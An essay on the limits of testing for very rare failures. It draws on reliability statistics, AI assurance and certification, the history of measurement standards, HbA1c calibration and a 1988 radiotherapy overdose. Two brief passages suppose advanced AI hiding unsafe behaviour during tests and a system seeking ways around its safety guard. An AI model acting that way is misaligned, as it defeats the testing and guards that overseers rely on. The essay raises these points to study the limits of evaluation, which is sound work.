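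## The case that very rare failures cannot be measured

Testers need only a few hundred conversations to show that an assistant misleads about one house buyer in ten. The failures that worry safety engineers most are far rarer. Aviation regulators, for example, want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even with a perfect definition of such a failure and an instrument that detected every one, testers could not show within a lifetime that a system meets this target.

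In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, who both worked at NASA, made this argument about the software that controls aircraft and reactors. Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, came to a similar conclusion the same year, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, even though, according to the standard itself, such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

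### Three billion hours

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of p failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the test must be so long that a system with rate p would get through it only 5% of the time:

e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = 2.996/p, or about 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | On one unit | On 10,000 units |
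|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs 4.7 billion hours instead of 3 billion. If engineers repair the fault, they have a new program, so strictly speaking the count of hours starts again at zero.

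Butler and Finelli calculated even longer times for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure when testing one unit, or 114 years when testing 10,000. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten. Ten units that run for a year without failing show only that the rate is below about one failure per 29,000 hours.

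Better instruments would not shorten these tests, because the calculation already assumes that the tester notices every failure and measures the hours exactly. This is a problem for the argument that measurement should come before engineering. Butler and Finelli saw two options, accepting a lower reliability that tests can confirm or giving up on confirming the required level by experiment, and they liked neither.

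### Copies, backups and experience

Software is easy to copy, so a tester could run a million copies in a data centre and finish three billion hours in four months. Butler and Finelli allow for something like this. A flight control program receives about ten inputs a second. If a program instead received one input a day, and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their target. Some uses of AI might be testable this way, such as a system that approves one change a day to a factory's settings.

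But the copies must all receive different, realistic inputs, and a simulator produces only the situations its designers thought of. Somebody also has to judge the results. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people will have to check 300,000 false alarms among three billion answers.

Engineers make hardware more reliable by installing several units that back each other up. The software equivalent is to have three teams write the same program separately and have the system use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours, and a tester could check each version's failure rate in five weeks. But if all three versions fail on the same inputs, the system fails as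 often as a single version, about once in 280 hours.

Separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These programs were fairly unreliable, with an average of seven failures per 10,000 inputs, so better ones might behave differently. A test could not confirm that they do, because if shared failures occurred once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none.

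Past experience is of limited help. As programmers remove bugs, the failure rate falls, and they can use the trend to predict later rates. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of repairs. On that trend, the program would reach their target once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

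Even a long record without failures doesn't show that failures are very rare. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a chance of t/(t + s) of surviving the next s hours. After ten years without a failure, it therefore has an even chance of lasting another ten. Evidence from similar systems can support a stronger claim, but that claim then depends mostly on how similar the systems are. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

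AI has further to go than the software of 1993 did. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, and considers it essentially impossible to get from there to one in a billion through statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose, since a misread photograph is not an accident and a car's camera sees the same pedestrian many times. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats one in a billion as only an analogy for work on AI alignment, because the field has no accident statistics, clear failure modes or stable conditions to give the number meaning. Running the same test for longer would also not help if an advanced model hides unsafe behaviour during it, as Navaie warns it may.

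None of this applies to failures that are merely uncommon. If a chatbot gives no harmful replies of a certain kind in 30,000 test conversations, a tester can show that it gives them less than once in 10,000. A shared reference for "harmful" would make that result more useful. Even below that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day could produce thousands of such replies daily.

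### Guards around the AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) think engineers should stop trying to build "safe AI" and aim for the safe use of AI. They would treat the AI component as an untrusted black box and surround it with independent checks, so that no single failure can cause an accident.

Suppose an AI drives a truck around a warehouse, and a separate laser guard brakes the truck whenever something comes within two metres. Tests show that the AI steers at a person less than once in 1,000 hours, and that the guard fails in fewer than one emergency in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one accident in ten million hours. Testers could establish both figures with 3,000 hours of driving and 30,000 staged emergencies, while a direct test of the whole truck would take 30 million hours.

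But the multiplication works only if the guard is as reliable in the emergencies that the AI causes as in the staged ones. Fog, for example, might confuse both the AI's camera and the laser. To rule this out by testing alone, the testers would have to watch the guard in 30,000 real emergencies. These happen at most once in 1,000 hours, so the test would again take at least 30 million hours. The guard may make the truck much safer, but nobody can show by testing alone how much safer.

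Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing is not enough. They want engineers to know how the system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. Engineers would set this out in an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The case for the truck might start from the claim that the truck hits people less than once in ten million hours in this warehouse. Narrower claims about the AI and the guard would support that claim, each with its own test results or analysis. The assumption that nothing disables both at once would be a separate claim, and a reviewer who knew about the fog could challenge it. The engineers might then add a rule that the truck stops when visibility is poor. An assurance case shows where the argument relies on something other than testing, but it does not make up for the missing hours of testing.

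The approach works best when the guard is simple. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can vouch for traditional software because they know exactly how it works. A guard that has to recognise pedestrians or judge whether a reply is misleading probably needs AI too, so its workings are also opaque and it may fail in the same cases as the system it guards. For general-purpose assistants, it is often hard even to define a correct output. A system can also cause harm when it works well, for example by giving a competent answer to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

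Bloomfield and Rushby's two-page position paper gives no data on how well such guards perform. They also regard AI with real general intelligence as a remote prospect. If they are wrong, a guard might have to stop a system that looks for ways around it, and failure rates from random emergencies would be little help in predicting whether it could.

### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once. For example, if a program looks up the nth entry in a list of ten, a tester can try many values of n, but a proof can show that for every n the program either reads one of the ten entries or refuses. Someone first has to write a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and a model of how the computer carries out each instruction. A small program then checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

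Experts used to need years for such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says the proofs are a billion lines long.

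According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that testers use to feed random data to the libraries. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

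The guarantee does not cover larger inputs or other ways of using the libraries, and it holds only for a model of the Linux operating system on a RISC-V processor. The x86 family of processors is much more common and harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about the behaviour of a complete x86 program, which the security company Zellic believes is the first such proof published. That proof still does not cover a chip that overheats and stops behaving as the model describes.

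A program can also run without crashing and still give wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They write that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part has become deciding what to prove. For the warehouse truck, engineers could prove that the guard's program orders a stop whenever the laser reads less than two metres. They would still need to measure whether the laser reads correctly in fog, and a traceable calibration would help.

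Proof is much harder to apply to the AI model itself. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that exact methods have worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons (computing units) but become impractical beyond a few thousand. Proving that an assistant never misleads a buyer would also require an exact definition of "mislead", which brings back the dispute over definitions.

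### Certifying AI by sampling

Levy and Perl propose to certify AI statistically instead. A public authority would set a range of conditions, such as glare or a scratched lens, and a limit on the probability of failure. The developer would test the system on random variations within that range, and it would pass if an upper bound on its failure probability was below the limit. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, for which they use aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour and require 99% confidence. They outline the procedure but report no trials of an actual braking system.

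They also point out that a formula by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives the required number of trials in advance, though they don't calculate it. After n trials, the chance that the true failure probability exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 0.01 gives n = 2.3/t². In the best case, the measured probability is zero and t can equal the limit, so the formula requires 2.3 divided by the square of the limit. A tester who counts failures and sees none needs about 4.6 divided by the limit in trials.

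| Limit per trial | Trials by Hoeffding's formula | Trials by counting, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,600 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

Testing the largest number of images in the table would take about 73,000 years at a million images per second. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's formula is notoriously conservative. Counting failures would take under 80 minutes at the same speed, but it would show a failure probability of one in a billion per image, whereas their limit is per hour. If the camera takes ten images a second and every misread image counts as a failure, meeting the hourly limit would require 170 trillion images, or more than five years of non-stop testing.

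Their own method, RoMA, needs far fewer trials because it doesn't rely on observing failures. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how much confidence the network has in the most likely wrong answer. If these figures follow a bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose the wrong answer. A second tool averages the results over many images.

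For a probability of one in a billion, the calculation has to rely on the curve six standard deviations from its centre, where a sample of 1,000 copies provides almost no information. Suppose one copy in a million has glare at an angle that hides the pedestrian. The sample would include no such copy 99.9% of the time, and the figures from the copies it did include might fit the curve perfectly. The system could then receive a certificate for one in a billion when its true failure probability was a thousand times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and falsely certify an unsafe system. Butler and Finelli's objection to extending a trend applies here too.

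RoMA has so far been tested on much higher failure rates. In one check on text with typing errors, it estimated that a model would answer correctly 94.44% of the time, while an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when the model fails about 5% of the time, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion. Text with typing errors also often fails the method's test for a bell curve, and RoMA cannot give a formal guarantee when that happens.

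Whichever formula the tester uses, the result applies to future use only if future inputs resemble the test inputs and occur in similar proportions. If a braking system passed in a city without trams, the result would not be valid for a city with them. Levy and Perl say a certificate lapses when conditions change materially and doesn't cover deliberate attacks. A developer would also have to repeat the test after every major update.

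Under these conditions, direct counting could certify limits down to perhaps one failure in a million trials, if a computer can generate and grade the trials. If people have to judge each answer, certifying even a limit of one in 1,000 requires 4,600 judgements with no failures. A limit of one in a million per image might help a regulator reject a poor braking system, but at ten images a second it still allows a misreading every 28 hours.

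## The case that standards grow out of practice

Levy and Perl want a public authority to fix the test conditions and the failure limit before a developer starts testing. Some historians and sociologists of science doubt that anyone can make good choices about these in advance. In the cases they have studied, people worked for decades with crude instruments and rival units, and good standards came out of that work. If these scholars are right, AI testers can't get a proper standard by waiting for one, because only testing can produce it.

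### How thermometers became reliable

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each kept their own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". A scale needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. The candidates included melting butter, the most severe cold of winter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. The makers faced a circular problem, because they needed a reliable thermometer to find out whether butter always melts at the same temperature, and they needed a fixed point to make one. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, recounts this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which NYU's lecture notes on the book quote at length.

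Boiling water became one of the usual fixed points for thermometers, but its temperature varies even when the air pressure doesn't. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s with two boiling marks, one at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently". Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan scientist, shook a flask of water for four weeks to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled off explosively. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and 100°C in metal. Chang repeated some of these experiments and saw water without air reach 108 or 109°C.

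All these people used thermometers whose makers had assumed that water boils at a fixed temperature. The assumption caused little error because the boiling point varies only slightly under ordinary conditions, as Chang explains in *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* Overheated water cools once it boils steadily, and people who used a metal pot and ordinary water, full of dissolved air, rarely saw large deviations. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society of London reduced the variations further by advising makers to hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, although two of its leading members disagreed about the theory behind this advice. A century later John Aitken showed that steam can cool below the boiling point without condensing if the air contains no dust, so the steam point had been steady partly because nobody had filtered the air.

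Fixing two points on a thermometer does not settle the scale between them. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26, although all three agree at 0 and 100. To tell which is right, an experimenter has to know how each liquid expands with heat, and measuring that requires a thermometer. De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40°C, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol 33.7 and the water 19.2, so mercury seemed the best. But the calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and the chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

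In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. NYU's notes reproduce his readings.

| Instruments in the same conditions | Readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two mercury thermometers, different glass | 360.5 and 354.0°C | 6.5°C |
| Two air thermometers, air at different densities | 339.7 and 339.4°C | 0.3°C |
| An air thermometer and one with another gas | 320.7 and 317.7°C | 3.0°C |

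Regnault chose air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C. His work showed that they were more consistent than their rivals, but did not prove that they were correct, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026). William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through thermodynamics. He and James Joule found by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes, according to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*.

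Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Each stage starts from the one before and then corrects it. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted the earliest instruments because the fluid rose when things felt hotter. Later they trusted the instruments over touch, for example when the same lukewarm water felt cool to a hand that had been in hot water and warm to a hand that had been in cold water. On this account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the questions of what temperature is and how to measure it cannot be answered independently of each other. The entry also reports Thomas Kuhn's stronger view, from 1961, that scientists usually accept a law long before they can measure well enough to test it. Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions contradicted some of the best measurements of its day,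 and chemists improved their methods by assuming that the law was true.

AI testers could use Regnault's method, since they also have no true value to check against. They could write two sets of prompts for the same test of lying and give both to one assistant. If it lies in 10% of conversations on one set and 25% on the other, they can reject the test without knowing how honest the assistant is.

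Passing Regnault's test would prove less about deception than it did about temperature, because his method assumes that a physical property has only one value in a given situation. Deception may not be a single quantity, as temperature turned out to be. The method also doesn't show which type of instrument to trust when each is consistent with itself but disagrees with the others. This may be true of the two tests of the house-selling assistants, counting lies and surveying misled buyers. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that concepts such as poverty are too varied for a single scale and need several measures.

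### Keeping the ohm the same everywhere

A laboratory with a good instrument still has to get other laboratories to agree with its measurements. In a 1993 article on metrology, Joseph O'Connell called this "the creation of universality by the circulation of particulars". In other words, a unit is the same in Berlin and Washington because people carry objects between the two cities, compare them and look after them.

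The ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, is a good example of a standard that grew out of practice. Silsbee (1949) recounts in *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* that early experimenters each specified their own standard, a piece of wire of a certain metal and length. A British committee founded in 1861 then sent copies of its own standard ohm to laboratories in several countries. In the 1880s companies were quickly building power stations and factories for electrical machinery, but there was no national standards laboratory until Germany founded one in 1887. Britain followed in 1899 and the United States in 1901. The industry therefore came before these laboratories but after the first shared ohm.

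In 1910 delegates from the British, French and German laboratories brought their resistors and standard cells (batteries with a very steady voltage) to Washington. The British and German ohms differed by ten parts in a million, and the committee recommended the average. For the volt, the committee averaged 104 cells from four countries. The delegates took their resistors and cells home with new values assigned to them, and the common units came into use in January 1911. The written specification for measuring the ampere was still incomplete, partly because different versions of the apparatus gave different results, and no official body ever adopted a full one.

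The units did not stay equal by themselves, and some countries' units later drifted nearly 0.01% from the average. The American laboratory usually compared its cells every month and dropped any that no longer agreed with the others. Like Regnault, its staff could check only for agreement. Gooday argues in *The Morals of Measurement* that historians have made too much of the standards themselves and too little of trust, since late Victorians found it hard to agree on which electricians, instruments and metals to trust.

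If AI testing works in the same way, publishing a procedure will achieve little unless somebody also keeps the reference cases, sends them to laboratories and investigates when the laboratories disagree. The need to keep test questions secret makes this harder, because sending them round, as was done with the standards that made the ohm universal, can spoil them.

### Distrusted officials and disputed tests

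The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that successful quantification always involves administration as well as discovery. Officials whose judgement is under suspicion adopt fixed rules of calculation because the rules seem to leave no room for favouritism. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams and waterways. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* (2007), Porter writes that engineers at the Corps practised cost-benefit analysis before economists became involved.

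Such a rule can end an argument without anyone learning the answer. Suppose a canal costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. If the Corps discounts future benefits at 3% a year, they are worth $129 million today and the canal pays for itself. At 6% they are worth $79 million, which is less than the canal costs. A rule that sets the rate at 3% protects the official who approves the canal, even if 3% is the wrong rate. But the protection is limited, since Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* notes that the Corps also had to keep Congress happy and that powerful opponents such as the railways could still contest its projects.

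Tests leave room for judgement too. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy*, a study of nuclear missile guidance, argues that missile accuracy emerged from conflict and cooperation among engineers, companies, armed services and politicians. The United States tested long-range missiles by firing them from California to a Pacific atoll, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Engineers could measure how far a warhead landed from its target on the test range. The dispute was about whether a missile would be as accurate on the wartime route, with different gravity along the way and less preparation, and the United States could not test that directly without firing one at the Soviet Union.

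Trevor Pinch, another sociologist, made the general point in 1993 that a test supports a claim about real use only if people accept that the test and real use are alike in the ways that matter. John Downer has since applied similar reasoning to aircraft certification. For AI, *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) objects to scoring a model on a single prompt, because what people say and write is always part of a longer exchange. A traceable reference for grading single replies would not answer that objection.

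### Standards that people can revise

A poor early standard for AI can therefore be worth having if people revise it. The history of electrical units supports this. In 1881 a congress in Paris set up a commission that defined the ohm by a column of mercury 106 cm long. By 1893 scientists knew that 106.3 cm was closer to the intended value. Anyone with an old result could convert it, since 100 old ohms equalled 99.7 new ones. In 1908 a conference in London gave the standard cell a provisional value of 1.0184 volts and expected later experiments to change it. Two years later a committee in Washington changed it to 1.0183.

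A revised AI benchmark rarely comes with such a conversion factor. If a laboratory replaces half the questions, one assistant's score may rise while its rival's falls. To link the two versions, the laboratory has to test the same assistants on both, or keep enough of the old questions to connect them on a Rasch scale. It also has much less time, because AI models change with every release. More than 150 years passed between Halley's complaint and Regnault's results, and water behaved the same way throughout. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018), which applies Chang's ideas to measuring the strength of scientific evidence, adds that Kelvin belonged to a community of scientists who all wanted to understand temperature better. A company that advertises its benchmark scores may have other priorities.

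The other consequence is that people can trust a measurement before anyone has shown it to be reliable. According to NYU's notes, the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin recorded −120°F in Siberia in the 1730s and trusted the reading. The mercury had frozen, and because mercury shrinks when it freezes, the thermometer showed a far lower temperature than the real one.

Laws can give a number even more authority. In 1893, a congress in Chicago defined the volt, the ampere and the ohm separately, although any two of them determine the third (one volt drives one ampere through one ohm). It also treated these units as equal to a set based on mechanical units, and the US Congress wrote this into law in 1894. Better measurements later showed that the two sets differed. With three separate definitions, even the relation between volts, amperes and ohms would have needed a correction factor. An international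 conference did not replace the scheme until 1908.

Early AI standards could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a law allows only assistants that lie in fewer than 5% of conversations. Assistant B, which never lies but misleads more buyers, would pass, while assistant A would fail. The makers of assistant B would then have a commercial reason to oppose a better test. Critics have also argued that calculated reactor risks carried more authority than the evidence justified. An early standard is most useful when people can easily replace it, and putting it into law makes that harder. Legislators could set a date for revising the test, as was done with the provisional volt, although few people stood to lose money from a change in the volt's fourth decimal place.

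### A common reference to improve on

People who want standards first have a good reply, which is that successive rounds of improvement need a shared reference to build on. Other scientists could interpret De Luc's 112.2°C because their thermometers had the same fixed points. Regnault's mercury thermometers all agreed at 0 and 100°C, so their disagreement at 350°C had to come from the instruments rather than from different scales. The delegates in Washington could find a difference of ten parts in a million only because both laboratories were trying to realise the same unit. Like the workmen Halley complained about, AI laboratories that each use their own attacks and their own grader can refine their tests for years without discovering that their results disagree.

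Chang's history supports most of this reply, since every round began from an earlier standard. But the earlier standard could be very rough. For thermometers it was a pot of ordinary water, with no stated uncertainty and no agreed explanation of why it worked. Sometimes there was hardly any reference at all. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, but Chang judges that each was as poorly established as the clay. The main strength of these methods was that their results agreed, although the critics still needed a common scale to notice this.

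Fisher, one of the strongest supporters of shared units, describes a similar sequence, in which laboratories first establish in their own experiments that a phenomenon exists and only then connect their measurements to a common reference. That leaves a narrower disagreement about how good the reference has to be before engineers can rely on it. A flawed but shared set of test cases would be enough to start with. The builders of power stations in the 1880s did not wait for national laboratories, but Silsbee's history covers their units and does not record deaths from electrocution.

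## Medical devices: whether a shared reference makes patients safer

The argument that standards must come first should be stronger in medicine than in most fields, because laboratories can test the same blood and compare results, and doctors can see what happens to the patients. The history of one blood test, HbA1c, also shows how good a reference has to be, because laboratories used a rough reference for years before they had an exact one.

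### A blood test with two references

Glucose in the blood sticks to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached at one specific place. Red cells circulate for about three and a half months, so the percentage of haemoglobin that is HbA1c reflects a person's average glucose over weeks, whereas an ordinary glucose test measures the level at a single moment. Doctors use HbA1c to monitor diabetes and, more recently, to diagnose it, with 6.5% or higher indicating the disease.

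English and Lenters-Westra report in *HbA1c method performance* that before 1993, different laboratories' HbA1c results for the same blood had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of more than 20%. If the average result for a patient's blood was 7%, the standard deviation was at least 1.4 points, so about a third of laboratories would have reported less than 5.6% or more than 8.4%. A result of 5.6% suggests a healthy person, while 8.4% suggests poorly controlled diabetes.

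Part of the trouble was that laboratories were measuring different things. Some reported all the haemoglobin with glucose attached, some a broad fraction called HbA1, and some HbA1c itself. Little (2003), in *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*, records that only half of the laboratories surveyed in 1993 reported HbA1c or an equivalent, compared with 98% at the end of 2002. Standardizing the test therefore included agreeing on what to measure, as those who put concepts first would expect.

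In 1993 the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a nine-year study, showed that the risk of complications rises with HbA1c. The researchers established this without an outside reference by keeping their own measurements consistent. When they switched to a faster measurement system, they kept running blinded samples on both systems to check that the two still agreed. But doctors elsewhere could not apply the finding, because a result of 7% from their own laboratory might not be equivalent to 7% in the trial.

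The American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a committee that April to solve this problem. The committee recommended the trial's own method as an interim reference, according to NGSP's *Background*. Researchers had already tried sending every laboratory the same "universal calibrator", but it worked only for some methods. Processing blood for storage changes it, so a method that is accurate on fresh blood may be inaccurate on processed blood. The certification programme that began in 1996, now called NGSP, therefore left calibration to the manufacturers. Its reference laboratories helped them match the trial's method and checked the results on fresh blood.

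| Date | Coefficient of variation between laboratories |
|---|---|
| Before 1993 | Over 20% |
| 2002 | Under 5% for most certified methods |
| 2010 | 3.5–4.2% for all methods together |
| 2026 | 2.5–2.7% for all methods together |

The last two rows come from Rohlfing's *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (2026). About 2,500 laboratories took part in the latest survey, and 96.8% to 98.8% of their results, depending on the sample, were within 6% of the reference value. For a patient whose true value is 7%, two thirds of laboratories would now report between about 6.8% and 7.2%. Better machines also contributed to the improvement, and the surveys can't separate their effect from that of the common reference.

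The exact reference became available only in 2002. A working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) purified HbA1c and ordinary haemoglobin, mixed them in known proportions and developed a procedure that measures HbA1c alone. This showed that the trial's method had also been counting other substances, so a result of 6% should have been about 4%.

Most of the improvement therefore happened while everybody was using a reference that read about two points too high. The error did little harm because it was steady. Doctors were comparing patients with the people in the trial, whose results were too high by the same amount. Once the exact reference existed, laboratories could convert between the two scales, much as electricians had converted old ohms into new ones. The IFCC reports HbA1c in millimoles per mole, and multiplying by 0.0915 and adding 2.15 gives the older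 percentage, so the diagnostic threshold of 48 becomes 6.5%.

Japan adopted less accurate values so that its results would agree with American ones. Its laboratories had a more specific method, which gave results 0.4 points lower and closer to the true value, but since April 2014 Japanese doctors have used only the American values. English and Lenters-Westra call this a step back scientifically, but it lets Japanese doctors compare a patient's result directly with the trial's.

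The history of HbA1c supports the view that a flawed but shared reference is enough to start with. It is weaker evidence that patients became safer. English and Lenters-Westra call the standardisation a "great success story" because laboratories now agree, but that agreement doesn't show how many complications were prevented. The measurement is still well linked to patients, since the trial showed what different levels of HbA1c mean for their health.

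Laboratories that agree on average can still disagree about individual patients. *Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials* compared results from British hospitals with those of a central laboratory. The averages were similar, but results for single blood samples differed widely, sometimes by enough to change a treatment decision.

### A legal duty to trace results

Under European law, companies that make laboratory tests must be able to trace the values they assign to their calibrators back to higher-order reference methods or materials. Directive 98/79/EC made this traceability a legal duty in 1998, and Regulation 2017/746, which replaced the directive, kept it. A hospital laboratory can't easily trace these values itself, because it buys the calibrator from the company that makes the machine.

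For HbA1c, the chain starts with the IFCC's pure substances. Its network of 21 reference laboratories uses them to assign values to pools of donated blood, and manufacturers use the pools to set the calibrators they supply to hospitals. English and Lenters-Westra give the European law as one reason the stopgap could not last, since the trial's method did not start from a pure substance. But the law strengthened an effort that was already under way, as the IFCC had set up its working group in 1994 and the American programme had started in 1996.

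It also can't supply a reference where none exists or make manufacturers elsewhere adopt one. For example, the College of American Pathologists' 2026 survey (CAP, 2026) found that manufacturers still needed to make their tests agree more closely for insulin and for C-peptide, a by-product of insulin production.

### Wrong diagnoses from a traceable test

In 2024, Trinity Biotech's HbA1c machines gave results that were too high in some English hospitals. *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), from the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, confirms that patients were wrongly diagnosed with diabetes or pre-diabetes. According to the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*, at least 55,000 people needed another blood test. One woman in Hull took the maximum dose of a diabetes drug for four months, and had stomach trouble and dizziness, before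 she learned that she did not have diabetes. NHS England considers the clinical risk of harm low.

One hospital in Luton invited more than 11,000 patients back for repeat tests, and about three quarters came. Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), a statement by specialists from the health service and from quality-assessment schemes, reports that 45% of the repeat tests showed that the first result was wrong by more than the permitted amount. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to a milder category for 21% of patients, and from the milder category to normal for another 21%.

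The manufacturer's calibrators seem to have been correct. According to Westgard QC's *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*, the manufacturer tested batches it had kept, and all of them passed against the IFCC's calibrators. In its notice to customers, the manufacturer discussed maintenance and traces of one sample carrying over into the next. A machine can misread a patient's blood even when its calibrator was correct on leaving the factory.

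The specialists also found that some laboratories had judged their results against the average of other laboratories using the same machine instead of the IFCC value. If a patient's true result is 6.2% and every such machine reads 6.6%, each laboratory agrees with its group, but the reading wrongly puts the patient above the threshold for diabetes. Regnault's method of testing thermometers had the same weakness because it relied on agreement between instruments of the same type. A shared error could also go unnoticed if AI evaluators checked one model's grading against that of closely related models.

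The American survey avoids this problem by comparing each type of machine with reference laboratories. In 2026, the 46 laboratories in the survey that used the same model, the Premier Hb9210, had average results 0.03 to 0.25 points *below* the reference values. The design can therefore work well, and a survey of this kind would show if it did not. The English specialists point to a simpler check, which is for each laboratory to track the average result of its own patients. Very few did so, though it would have revealed the error months earlier. This check needs no outside reference, but it does require some reason to think that diabetes has not suddenly become more common in the population.

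A test can also pass a survey and still give the wrong diagnosis. Laboratories accredited by the College of American Pathologists must be within 6% of the reference value, and NGSP (2026) notes that US rules have allowed 8% since January 2025. A laboratory that reads 6% too high reports a true 6.2% as almost 6.6%, above the threshold. People close to the threshold are most at risk of such errors, even when average agreement is good.

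### From a national laboratory to a hospital beam

In radiotherapy, too much radiation injures the patient, and too little may let the tumour survive. *Dosimetry audits in Taiwan radiotherapy departments* describes a common recommendation to keep the dose to the primary target, usually the tumour, within 5% of the prescribed value.

The dose has its own calibration chain. A national laboratory calibrates the hospital's radiation meter in a beam of known dose. A hospital physicist then puts the meter in the hospital's beam, under fixed conditions, and works out how much radiation the machine delivers per minute. Staff use this output to calculate the length of each treatment. *Dose delivery uncertainty in photon beam radiotherapy* divides the process into seven steps, of which the national laboratory controls only the first, and combines their uncertainties by the square-root rule. The combined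 figure accounts for small uncertainties in each step but not for a physicist's mistake.

On 12 February 1988, staff at the Royal Devon and Exeter hospital installed a new radioactive cobalt source in a treatment machine and calibrated it wrongly. The machine then delivered 25% too much radiation, so a session meant to give 2 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) gave 2.5. Nobody noticed until 12 July, when staff reported side effects in a few patients. Somebody then checked the machine and found the error immediately.

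Two weeks later, Edwina Currie, a junior health minister, told Parliament that the machine had treated 153 patients in that time (Hansard, 1988). The British Medical Journal's *Radiation dose error undetected for 10 years* (1992) gave a later count of over 200.

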